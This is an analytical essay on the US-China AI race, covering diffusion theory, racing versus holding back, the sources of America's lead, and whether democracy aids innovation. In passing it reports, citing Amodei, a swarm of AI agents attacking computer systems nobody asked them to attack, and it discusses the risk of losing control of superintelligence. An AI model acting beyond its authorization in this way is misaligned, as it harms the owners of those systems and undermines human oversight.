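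The leading country's influence on norms probably depends more on its AI sales than on its models' test scores. The White House claimed that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the standards, and in Anthropic's bad scenario, Beijing gains influence by selling cheaper, second-tier models.

A lead also gives a government time to work on safety, but the government may not use it that way. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want an international safety regime. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. That judgement now looks a little harsh, because Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation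 and competition* (2026).

### Diffusion and self-improving AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries won earlier technological contests much more by spreading inventions widely than by inventing them first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares three industrial revolutions. He attributes Britain's rise in the first less to its dominance of the cotton trade than to the many mechanics who used iron machinery across its industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead in chemical research, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this was because America trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and standardised parts, so machine tools spread from one industry to the next. A century later, Japan took much of the world market in consumer electronics and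 memory chips, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. But computers spread faster through the American economy, and Japan's did not overtake it.

Ding calls inventions like these general-purpose technologies. They take decades to raise productivity, because firms must first reorganise their work and enough people must learn to use them. If AI is the same, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters much less than how many competent engineers a country has and how many firms can employ them. That would not guarantee a win for China, which Ding has also argued is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. There is also little evidence about AI in Chinese offices and hospitals.

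The theory is also relevant to war. Katzke and Futerman draw on an article by Ding and Allan Dafoe that compares AI with electricity. They argue that if AI improves gradually, other countries can keep up without being at the frontier, so no country would get far enough ahead to dominate. Anthropic partly agrees. It treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate fronts of the competition, and it says the race has no finish line.

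Amodei replies that AI, unlike electricity, can help to build better versions of itself. The leader's models would speed up its research, and its lead might then grow until nobody could catch up. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build better AI.

This would break Ding's pattern because a country that stayed the same number of months behind would fall further and further short of the leader's ability. Suppose the ability of the best AI doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, then in six weeks, along a smooth curve. A country that stays six months behind has two thirds of the leader's ability after the first doubling, half after the second, a third after the third and a fifth after the fourth. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and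 colleagues quote, think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months would equal 10 to 20 years of progress at the old speed.

Nobody knows how long such an acceleration could last. Researchers still need chips and time for experiments, and a follower can copy the leader's work. Chinese labs caught up with Mythos Preview at hacking during the same months that Amodei saw progress speed up. That is some evidence against a runaway lead, but not decisive evidence, because the same lag in months can mean a growing gap in ability when progress accelerates. Ding's history is also limited, since it rests on three cases, and in none of them could the technology do research. For now, the visible effects of AI fit his account better, because both countries are still working out how to use the models they have. But someone who expects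 AI to take over most AI research within a few years has reason not to rely on his account.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, concludes that US-linked people and organisations have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the race to superintelligence, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, much as Rapley does.

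He also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which describes technology companies spreading the idea through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. One example is an essay against safety regulation by Marc Andreessen, who invests in companies that such regulation would restrain. Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

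Rendall and colleagues add that neither country behaves as the nuclear powers did. They don't see the same secrecy or controls on technology, and the US government has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing for world domination.

The lobbying proves little about China, since an argument can be true even if it serves the people who make it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's view does not imply that Beijing is content to follow, which would be hard to reconcile with its 2017 plan. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models, which would be a step towards the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues found missing. There is a fairly good case that China has no crash programme for superintelligence, but a weaker case that it would not start one, because its labs are only months behind and the government could change its mind quickly.

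American policy could affect whether China races to develop AI. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, people who favour racing usually claim that China would race whatever America did, so diplomacy would be pointless. If they are wrong, an American crash programme could provoke China into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman criticize the case for racing while granting its two main premises. These are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care most about survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. For the first premise to hold, AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a weaker country could still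 threaten to destroy American cities.

If all this is true, Beijing has a strong reason to attack before the Americans finish. It could strike data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for America to avoid this and reject each of them:

- China might not understand the stakes. But then China is not racing, and America has no need to.
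- America might hide the project. But its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away.
- China might think it could still win. But it would think so only in a close race, in which America has no time to spare for safety.

Spying makes matters worse. If China can steal American methods, it keeps up, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force.

The military premise also makes losing control of AI more dangerous. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would threaten its own makers if it stopped obeying them. The premise requires a sudden leap, which would leave them little time to check whether their methods of control still worked, and a race would tempt them to move researchers from safety to capabilities. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 commission that urged America to compete harder, has come to share some of this worry. In a paper quoted by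 Rendall and colleagues, he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei believes that Chinese developers would take risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Chinese labs do publish fewer safety tests. But Amodei's essay also describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, so America would still face the problem of controlling AI if it won.

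Katzke and Futerman's last objection is that victory might destroy what Americans want to defend. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Amodei also takes this risk seriously, and his list of possible abusers of AI starts with the Chinese Communist Party but includes democratic governments and AI companies. If the lead is meant to protect democracy, limits on the American government's own use of AI serve that purpose too.

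### Would both countries rather hold back?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race as long as the other holds back too. They illustrate it with these payoffs.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 10 for each | America 0, China 2 |
| America races | America 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

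Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, which requires little trust. But this result depends heavily on the low value of racing alone, which is 2 here. If that value is *w*, *p* must be above 1 / (11 − *w*). At *w* = 9, the threshold is one half. If *w* is above 10, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

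So the disagreement is about how good it would be to win alone. People who expect to keep control of superintelligence and don't expect China to attack will set *w* high. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which America would rationally race, because it believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. The numbers are illustrative, and the example leaves out war. If racing also brought a 15% chance of a war as bad as either outcome, the total risk from racing would be 23.5%, which is more than the 20% risk from holding back, so America should hold back.

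Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a war would happen soon, because most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they also note that America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that clear signs of AI rapidly improving itself could change minds. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but America also has less to gain from winning the AI race.

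Taiwan is an obvious place for a war to start because it has chip factories and China claims it. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Beijing might move against the island if it believed American companies were close to AGI. He thinks Beijing could see the American lead, which Washington regards as a safety margin, as "a closing window".

This is awkward for Anthropic's plan, which would close off smuggling, rented data centres and distillation, all of which help China keep up without using force. Amodei answers that an even race would be worse, because neither side could slow down without letting the other get ahead. He would have American companies use some of their lead to work on safety, but not fall behind China.

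A lead big enough to make America careful may also frighten China. Much depends on what Beijing expects Washington to do with it, and Amodei's own words are unlikely to reassure Beijing. Katzke and Futerman note that he has called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another.

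One option is for the two countries to compete over ordinary AI but agree not to race to superintelligence. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America could win the commercial race, but that the superintelligence race could be "only survived". Katzke and Futerman also separate the two, and expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That was more plausible when they wrote it in December 2024. According to Amodei, companies across the industry now use their AI to build its successors. The commercial race and the race to superintelligence may increasingly involve the same companies, chips and models, which would make it hard to stop one and continue the other.

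### How Chinese officials and experts see it

China's Foreign Ministry prefers not to speak of a race. In May its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to work together on development and governance. Bessent thinks the Chinese are willing to talk only because America is ahead. In September, after Amodei proposed that democracies slow down without giving up their lead, Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hinder good global governance.

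*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reported Guo's reply and the views of Chinese experts. Xin Qiang, who studies America at Fudan University, said that worry about China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside in Washington, and that AI governance should not become a way to "lock in existing technological advantages". Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, objected to the use of AI to "contain competitors" and predicted that America would fail to hold China back.

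The article criticises both Trump, who wants to stay ahead of China and dismisses warnings about AI, and Amodei, who wants to slow down. Together, its criticisms amount to accusing both American camps of trying to contain China, Trump's by staying ahead and Amodei's by slowing down only as far as the American lead allows.

The charge has some basis. In Anthropic's good scenario, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". Amodei has written that a democratic coalition with the best AI could "contain" autocracies. His main reasons are surveillance and the threat of conquest, and neither Guo nor the experts in the article answer them. China also plans to lead the world in AI, which makes it harder for Beijing to object when others seek an advantage. People who speak to a state newspaper are not free to criticise their own government, so their agreement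 is weak evidence of what Chinese experts think in private. Xin's remark about safety still fairly describes Bessent's position in June, when he ranked the danger of China getting ahead above the dangers of AI itself.

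## Does competition between firms give America its lead?

Many Americans credit their country's lead to its economic system, which they say produces better AI than a state can get by directing its own firms. Private companies compete, investors pay for risky projects, universities attract talented foreigners, and allies supply the best equipment. Anthropic, which is itself part of this system, praises it as an "exceptionally innovative ecosystem of companies in democratic nations".

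The claim is partly right. American capital, foreign researchers and allied chip factories help explain the lead. Competition between AI companies probably speeds up progress too, but it explains little of the gap with China, because Chinese companies also compete fiercely. Governments did more to create the American advantage than the claim implies.

### Who built the chip supply chain?

America's largest lead is in compute. Anthropic attributes this lead to export controls and to decades of research by companies such as Nvidia, its Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

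These companies had to beat strong rivals. TSMC overtook Intel in manufacturing, and ASML's Japanese competitors never brought an extreme ultraviolet machine to market. But the winners now face little competition. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines. So America and its allies are furthest ahead in one of the least competitive parts of the AI industry.

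Governments helped start these industries. In the 1960s the American armed forces and space programme bought most of the early integrated circuits, before ordinary businesses could afford them. American national laboratories did some of the early research on extreme ultraviolet printing. Taiwan's government chose chipmaking as an industry to develop, put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, and then let the company compete for foreign customers. TSMC is therefore a poor example of markets beating state direction.

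Beijing has spent heavily on chips and still lags, but it is hard to tell how much of the lag comes from bad planning, because export controls have stopped Chinese firms from buying the best equipment. The lag therefore gives only uncertain support to the market side of the argument. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, writes that without limits on its access to American compute, China would have had everything it needed to develop AI "at par or superior to America's". If that is right, America's innovative ecosystem would not have kept it ahead without the controls.

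### Capital and new companies

Private investors put 23 times as much money into American AI companies as into Chinese ones in 2025. They also funded 1,953 new companies in the United States and 161 in China, according to Stanford HAI.

Anthropic shows why competition between firms matters. Dario Amodei worked at Google and then OpenAI, which he left at the end of 2020. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations event, he explained that he left because he thought OpenAI's leaders did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. He and his colleagues found investors for a rival company, which now makes some of the best models in the world. A government that had already chosen OpenAI as its national champion might not have paid for a second company run by people who had just left OpenAI.

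Chinese state funding makes up for some of the country's shortfall in private investment. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that government guidance funds, which invest for profit and to serve state priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investment since 2013 totals $757 billion in America and $132 billion in China. Adding all the guidance money to the Chinese total would cut America's lead from almost 6:1 to about 2.4:1. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the estimate of state money is uncertain.

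Plentiful capital lets new companies enter the market, but only a few can compete at the frontier. When Amodei and his colleagues first measured how models improve with more compute, training one cost $1,000 to $10,000, which a university could afford. By early 2025, he told CFR, the industry was getting to models that cost between $100 million and $10 billion. In 2025, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count, and universities working alone produced one. According to Amodei, only three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models before DeepSeek.

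### Does more competition mean more innovation?

Economists have disagreed since at least the 1940s about whether competition encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued that competition can discourage innovation by reducing the profits that reward it. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product than a competitive firm does, because the new profits would partly replace those the monopolist already earns.

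In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found evidence for both views. They studied 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. To measure innovation, they counted each company's patents, weighting each by how often later patents cited it. To measure competition, they took each company's operating profit, subtracted an estimated cost of capital, and divided by sales. They then averaged this margin across each industry and subtracted it from 1. A score of 1 means perfect competition, in which prices only just cover costs, and a lower score means companies have more power to charge above cost.

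If *c* is the competition score, their preferred estimate is:

expected patents = exp(387.46*c* − 204.55*c*² + industry and year effects)

The curve is an upside-down U. It peaks at *c* = 387.46 / (2 × 204.55), or about 0.95, which means a profit margin of about 5%. An industry with a 10% margin would produce 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin would produce 44% fewer.

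Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, because a successful inventor may drive out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition that came from government policy, and got nearly the same curve. These policies were Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, the European single market, and rulings by Britain's competition authority.

Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are. When two companies have equally good technology, tougher competition cuts the profit they make without innovating, so each has more reason to pull ahead. A company that is behind has less reason to try, because competition reduces the profit it would make by catching up. Where competition is weak, companies rarely pull ahead, so most industries have level rivals and more competition increases innovation. Where it is intense, one company soon pulls ahead, more of the innovating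 is left to discouraged followers, and further competition reduces innovation.

Later findings about the curve differ. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers, and suggested that British industries might have had more evenly matched rivals. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the original data and found the upside-down U again, with a probability above 99%, but only by assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry, from textiles to telecoms. He also doubted that profit margins are a good measure of competition, or patents a good measure of innovation. Griffith, who co-wrote the original study, and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, judged that the finding had "held up reasonably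 well", and that on average the link between competition and innovation is more positive than negative.

Frontier AI does not fit well on the curve. Almost all the British industries had margins between zero and about 15%. Nvidia's operating profit is more than half its sales, which puts it far beyond the curve's left end. An AI developer that spends more than it earns falls beyond the right end, however few rivals it has. So the formula can't show whether AI has too much competition or too little.

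According to the theory behind the curve, competition should push OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to innovate because their models are similarly good. The theory also suggests that fierce competition could discourage Chinese labs, which are some months behind. One reason it hasn't may be that they can catch up cheaply through open-weight models and distillation.

In Aghion and colleagues' model, easier copying makes level companies try less hard, because a lead is worth less, but it also brings rivals level more often. The second effect is stronger, so easier copying raises the highest rate of innovation an industry can reach. If AI works in the same way, distillation could narrow America's lead while speeding up AI as a whole. However, the model assumes that a leader can never get more than one step ahead and so stops innovating until its rival catches up, whereas AI companies clearly keep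 innovating when they are ahead.

### Would breaking up big technology companies help China?

Large technology companies have long argued that breaking them up would help China. In April 2018 a photographer captured the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had prepared for a Senate hearing. They included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in saying so. The argument is stronger for AI than for social media, because training a frontier model takes so much money. Google, for example, can pay for research and its own chips with profits from search advertising.

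The main reply is that dominant companies also hold back innovation. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, they can make their products work badly with a rival's, as the European Commission accused Microsoft of doing in 2004, or buy the rival. AI companies have also found ways to get much of what they want without buying the whole company. In July 2025, according to Stanford HAI, Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. Such deals may reward founders and encourage more people to start companies, but they also remove possible rivals.

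There is little direct evidence on break-ups. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a study which found that innovation rose substantially after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T. But another study they cite found that companies in cartels prosecuted in America had innovated more while the cartel was operating, perhaps because its profits paid for research. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the upside-down U is no reason to be lenient with companies that have market power.

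The history of AI suggests that big companies matter more as investors and suppliers than as inventors of every advance. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, used it to build ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic later relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for money and computing power. A break-up that cut off this support could slow American AI, at least for a time. Blocking deals like Google's with Windsurf would be less risky, because it would leave the large companies' research and computing power intact.

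### Competition inside China

China's AI industry does not look like a state monopoly. Stanford HAI's list of organisations that released notable models in 2025 includes eight Chinese companies and six American ones.

| American company | Notable models | Chinese company | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | Alibaba | 11 |
| Google | 12 | DeepSeek | 4 |
| Anthropic | 7 | ByteDance | 3 |
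| xAI | 5 | Moonshot | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | Z.ai | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 | MiniMax | 2 |
| | | Ant Group | 1 |
| | | Baidu | 1 |

The top three American companies released 38 models, or 76% of the national total of 50. The top three Chinese companies released at most 18, or 60% of a total of 30. By this measure, the American industry is more concentrated. The figures are approximate because the count includes some joint projects more than once and gives minor and major models equal weight.

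Chinese companies also learn quickly from one another because many of them release open-weight models. A new Chinese lab can start from a rival's published model, while the weights of GPT and Claude are private and unavailable to other American labs. Most developers everywhere still keep their training code secret, and 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 came without it.

Moonshot's history is much like Anthropic's. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China, started the company in 2023 and raised more than a billion dollars, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, an analysis by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. China can evidently produce start-ups that challenge established companies, even though its private investors have far less money than America's.

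This weakens the contrast between American markets and Chinese planning. In China, the state supplies money and sets goals, and companies compete over how to reach them. Competition may explain why both countries are moving fast, but it can't explain why one is ahead, since both have it.

Patents offer some evidence that American innovation is better than China's, though there is less of it. China received 74% of the world's AI patents in 2024 and the United States 12%, according to Stanford HAI. But American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010, and Chinese ones 30%. Aghion and colleagues also used citations to judge a patent's value. The measure is imperfect, partly because inventors tend to cite patents from their own country.

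### Where the researchers come from

Foreign talent is a more distinctive American strength than competition. *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, found that 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes magazine's list of top AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. This measure slightly exaggerates the role of immigrants, because a company with several founders needs only one immigrant to count. *Most of America's Most Promising AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted individual founders as well as companies on the 2019 list. Immigrants were 42% of the founders, though 66% of the companies had at least one. An estimated 72% of the immigrant founders had first come to America on student visas.

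Many of America's best researchers come from China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with a sample of 675 authors whose papers had been accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of these, 59% worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. Among those working in America, 27% had earned their first degree in China and 31% in the United States.

The sample included 100 researchers who had studied in China and then worked in America. By late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. That is a high rate given years of visa delays and suspicion of espionage. But the few who left can matter a great deal, and Yang Zhilin was one of them.

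Fewer researchers seem to be coming to America in the first place. At NeurIPS in 2022, the American share of leading researchers was down to 42% and the Chinese share was up to 28%. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from The Economist showing that about half the researchers at the 2025 conference had begun their studies in China. Nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed there, more than double the share in 2019. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* notes that the DeepSeek team that surprised investors in January 2025 had been educated entirely in China.

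Opportunities in China are part of the reason. Chinese companies went to NeurIPS in 2025 to recruit researchers living abroad, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and Tencent had recently hired Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI. Ten years earlier, researchers who wanted to work at the frontier had little choice but to go to the United States.

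### New limits on immigration and research

American policy has also made it harder to come. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. New enrolments of international students fell 17.7% in the 2025–26 academic year (Nair, 2026, *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*). They fell another 15% in 2026–27, according to a survey of 809 institutions (The Korea Times, 2026, *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%*). That left about 30% fewer new students than two years earlier.

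The universities in the survey blamed visa problems and travel restrictions, but also cost and competition from other countries. 95% of them said students would probably look elsewhere if the government limited Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work in America temporarily after their studies. The number of people on it rose by 14% in autumn 2025, according to IIE's *Fall 2025 Snapshot on International Student Enrollment* (2025), because earlier, larger groups of students were still graduating. A year later, that number was also falling.

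Most of these students don't study AI, so Stanford HAI's data on researchers are more relevant. The institute counts the AI authors and inventors who move to each country, minus those who leave. On a 12-month rolling average, America's net gain fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, a drop of 92%. The data leave out researchers based in China, so they can't show how many Chinese scientists went home. America still had over four times as many AI authors and inventors as India, which had the second most in the data.

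For 2026, the administration proposed cutting more than half the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the computer science research at American universities. Congress kept most of the money, but the threat of cuts can still do harm, because a doctoral student needs several years of funding and may choose another country if next year's grant is in doubt.

These changes will probably affect the lead slowly. Someone who would have started a doctorate in 2026 might not have led a research team until the 2030s, and most of the people who built today's models are still in America. If AI soon does most AI research, as Amodei expects, the lost students may matter less than chips and capital. If that takes longer, the United States will have given up one of the few advantages that China cannot easily copy.

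## Do democracies innovate better than autocracies?

Democracies produce more innovation than autocracies on average, but they also tend to be richer, so the comparison doesn't show that democracy is the cause. Researchers who follow countries as they become democratic disagree about whether innovation rises as a result. In facial recognition, one branch of AI, repression in China seems to have helped companies innovate.

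### Why politics might matter

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that people learn by trial and error. Someone proposes an idea, others look for mistakes in it, and the criticism improves the ideas that survive. This works only if critics can speak without fear. Stalin, for example, backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the Soviet state dismissed or imprisoned biologists who disagreed. Soviet genetics took decades to recover. Researchers now call the claim that democracy promotes innovation the Popper hypothesis.

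But Soviet physicists had more freedom, because Stalin needed an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union later put the first satellite into orbit. A 2006 theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson helps explain the difference. New technology can move wealth and power to new people, so a ruler may block it even if it would make the country richer. Emperor Francis I of Austria opposed a railway because he feared it would bring revolution. In their theory, rulers are most likely to block technology when they face little political competition but still fear losing power. A very secure ruler has less to fear, and a foreign threat makes blocking riskier, since a backward country may lose a war.

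By this reasoning, China's leaders have little cause to block AI as a whole, because they are well entrenched and have a powerful rival. But they may still block uses of AI that threaten them, or they may frighten the people who build it. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for about three months after he criticised Chinese regulators in 2020. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) cite his case in *AI-tocracy* as a sign that even China's most successful entrepreneurs are not safe from the state.

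An autocracy also has advantages. It can pay for a technology without winning a vote, order police forces and hospitals to use it, and collect data from people who cannot refuse. In 2009 the columnist Tom Friedman wrote that China's ruling party could "just impose the politically difficult but critically important policies" a society needs (quoted in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019). Ten years later Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data (reported in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022). But such a government can impose bad policies just as easily, and if Popper was right, it will take longer to notice its mistakes.

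### Testing the Popper hypothesis

Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, tested whether democracy increases innovation, using data from 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a country's patents rise from 100 to 150 a year after it becomes democratic, while patents in similar countries that stay autocratic rise from 100 to 140. The method attributes only 10 of the 50 extra patents to democracy, because the other 40 would probably have come anyway.

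"Does Democracy Cause Innovation? An Empirical Test of the Popper Hypothesis" measured innovation by the number of patents, their originality, and how often later patents cited them. It found that democracy had no direct positive effect on any of the three. The higher level of innovation in democracies may therefore come from other things they have in common, such as wealth.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues) uses patent and trademark applications from 132 countries between 1980 and 2017, and later researchers count it as evidence that democracy promotes innovation. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) looks for indirect effects that could explain the mixed results. It finds that democracy affects innovation mainly by improving how a society processes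 information, and less by creating market-friendly institutions.

This indirect effect is closer to what Popper had in mind than a direct link between elections and patents, but it is harder to establish. Good universities, for example, could help a country both handle information and innovate better, and researchers would then mistakenly attribute the universities' effect to democracy.

### Democracy and economic growth

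The evidence that democracy makes countries richer is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more innovative. Acemoglu and colleagues studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and, using their measure of democracy, counted 122 changes to democracy and 71 away from it.

The main difficulty is that countries often become democratic after an economic slump. If researchers ignore the slump, they can mistake its effects, or the recovery from it, for effects of democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore included each country's recent income in their main equation:

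log income = *β* × democracy + *γ*₁ × log income last year + … + *γ*₄ × log income four years ago + country effect + year effect

The country effect captures lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the year effect captures shocks common to all countries. Democracy raises income by *β* at first. Most of that gain carries over into the next year, when democracy adds to it again, so the total grows towards *β* / (1 − the sum of the *γ*s). In one version of the estimate, for a fairly poor country, *β* is 0.74% and the *γ*s add up to 0.963. The eventual gain is 0.74 / 0.037, or 20%, and about 16 percentage points of that arrive within 25 years.

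Two other methods gave similar results. One compared countries that became democratic with autocracies whose incomes had followed a similar path. The other used regional waves of democratisation, such as the one in Eastern Europe after 1989. A wave in neighbouring countries makes a country more likely to change regime for reasons that have little to do with its own economic prospects. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that democracy raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

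Later work mostly supports a positive effect of democracy on growth but disagrees about its size. Eberhardt showed that the results were sensitive to dropping a few deliberately chosen observations. His *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (2022) allows the effect to differ between countries and finds an average gain of about 10%, at most half of recent estimates. *Does democracy cause growth* (2019), which combines many earlier studies, also supports a positive effect, which is about a third as large as that of education and skills and varies between regions and decades. However, Eberhardt and Boese argue in *Democracy Doesn't Always Happen Overnight* that treating democratisation as a single event substantially underestimates its benefits, because countries usually liberalise in stages and some turn back.

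The relationship between democracy and growth may also have changed. Between 2001 and 2022, more democratic countries grew more slowly on average, which was not true in the 1980s and 1990s. This is only a correlation, and poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting existing technology. Still, the data Acemoglu and colleagues used end in 2010, so they don't cover most of this period.

### Growth, patents and frontier AI

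The growth result does not support the Popper hypothesis, because a country can get richer without inventing anything, for example by sending more children to school or building more factories. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy probably raises growth in roughly this way, through schooling, health care, economic reform and perhaps investment.

They also looked at total factor productivity, which is how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. This is the closest of their measures to innovation. The estimated effect of democracy after 25 years ranged from −12% to +7%, depending on the method, and none of the estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. These results don't support the Popper hypothesis, but the range is too wide to rule out a useful effect.

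Patents measure innovation more directly than income does, but a patent is weak evidence that its owner can train a good model. China, for example, has a large lead in AI patents but does not have the best models.

Frontier AI is also an extreme outcome, whereas an average across 156 countries describes what usually happens to a country's inventors when its government changes. Only a handful of companies, with enormous numbers of chips, build frontier models, and most democracies have no such company. Democracy could improve research in the average country without affecting who builds the best model. It could also do little for the average country but help the few that already have the money and chips a great deal.

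### Police demand for facial recognition

The most direct evidence about AI comes from within China. Beraja and colleagues studied whether the state's wish to control its people had helped China's facial recognition companies. They combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 companies.

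They first compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had increased little before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local economic crisis, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers used weather data. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm in a city can affect whether people there protest too, but it has no obvious effect on what the city's police buy three months later. The researchers had a computer choose the combinations of 18 kinds of weather data that best predicted unrest. Unrest predicted this way also led to more police purchases, and the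 estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

This second result is less precise than it looks. The method divides the data at random, and the median effect across 100 different random divisions was only 0.24. Weather alone did not predict unrest well, so the method depends on combining it with protests elsewhere, which might alarm the police directly. Comparing prefectures in the same quarter removes the effect of nationwide alarm, but not of alarm that varies by place.

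Police purchases of facial recognition appear to have reduced unrest. When the weather favoured protest, it led to about a quarter less unrest for each standard deviation increase in the facial recognition that local police had already bought. Purchases by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from better local government in general.

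The researchers then followed companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Before the contract, these companies were not growing unusually fast. Two years after it, they had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 49%, and about five of those were for commercial customers.

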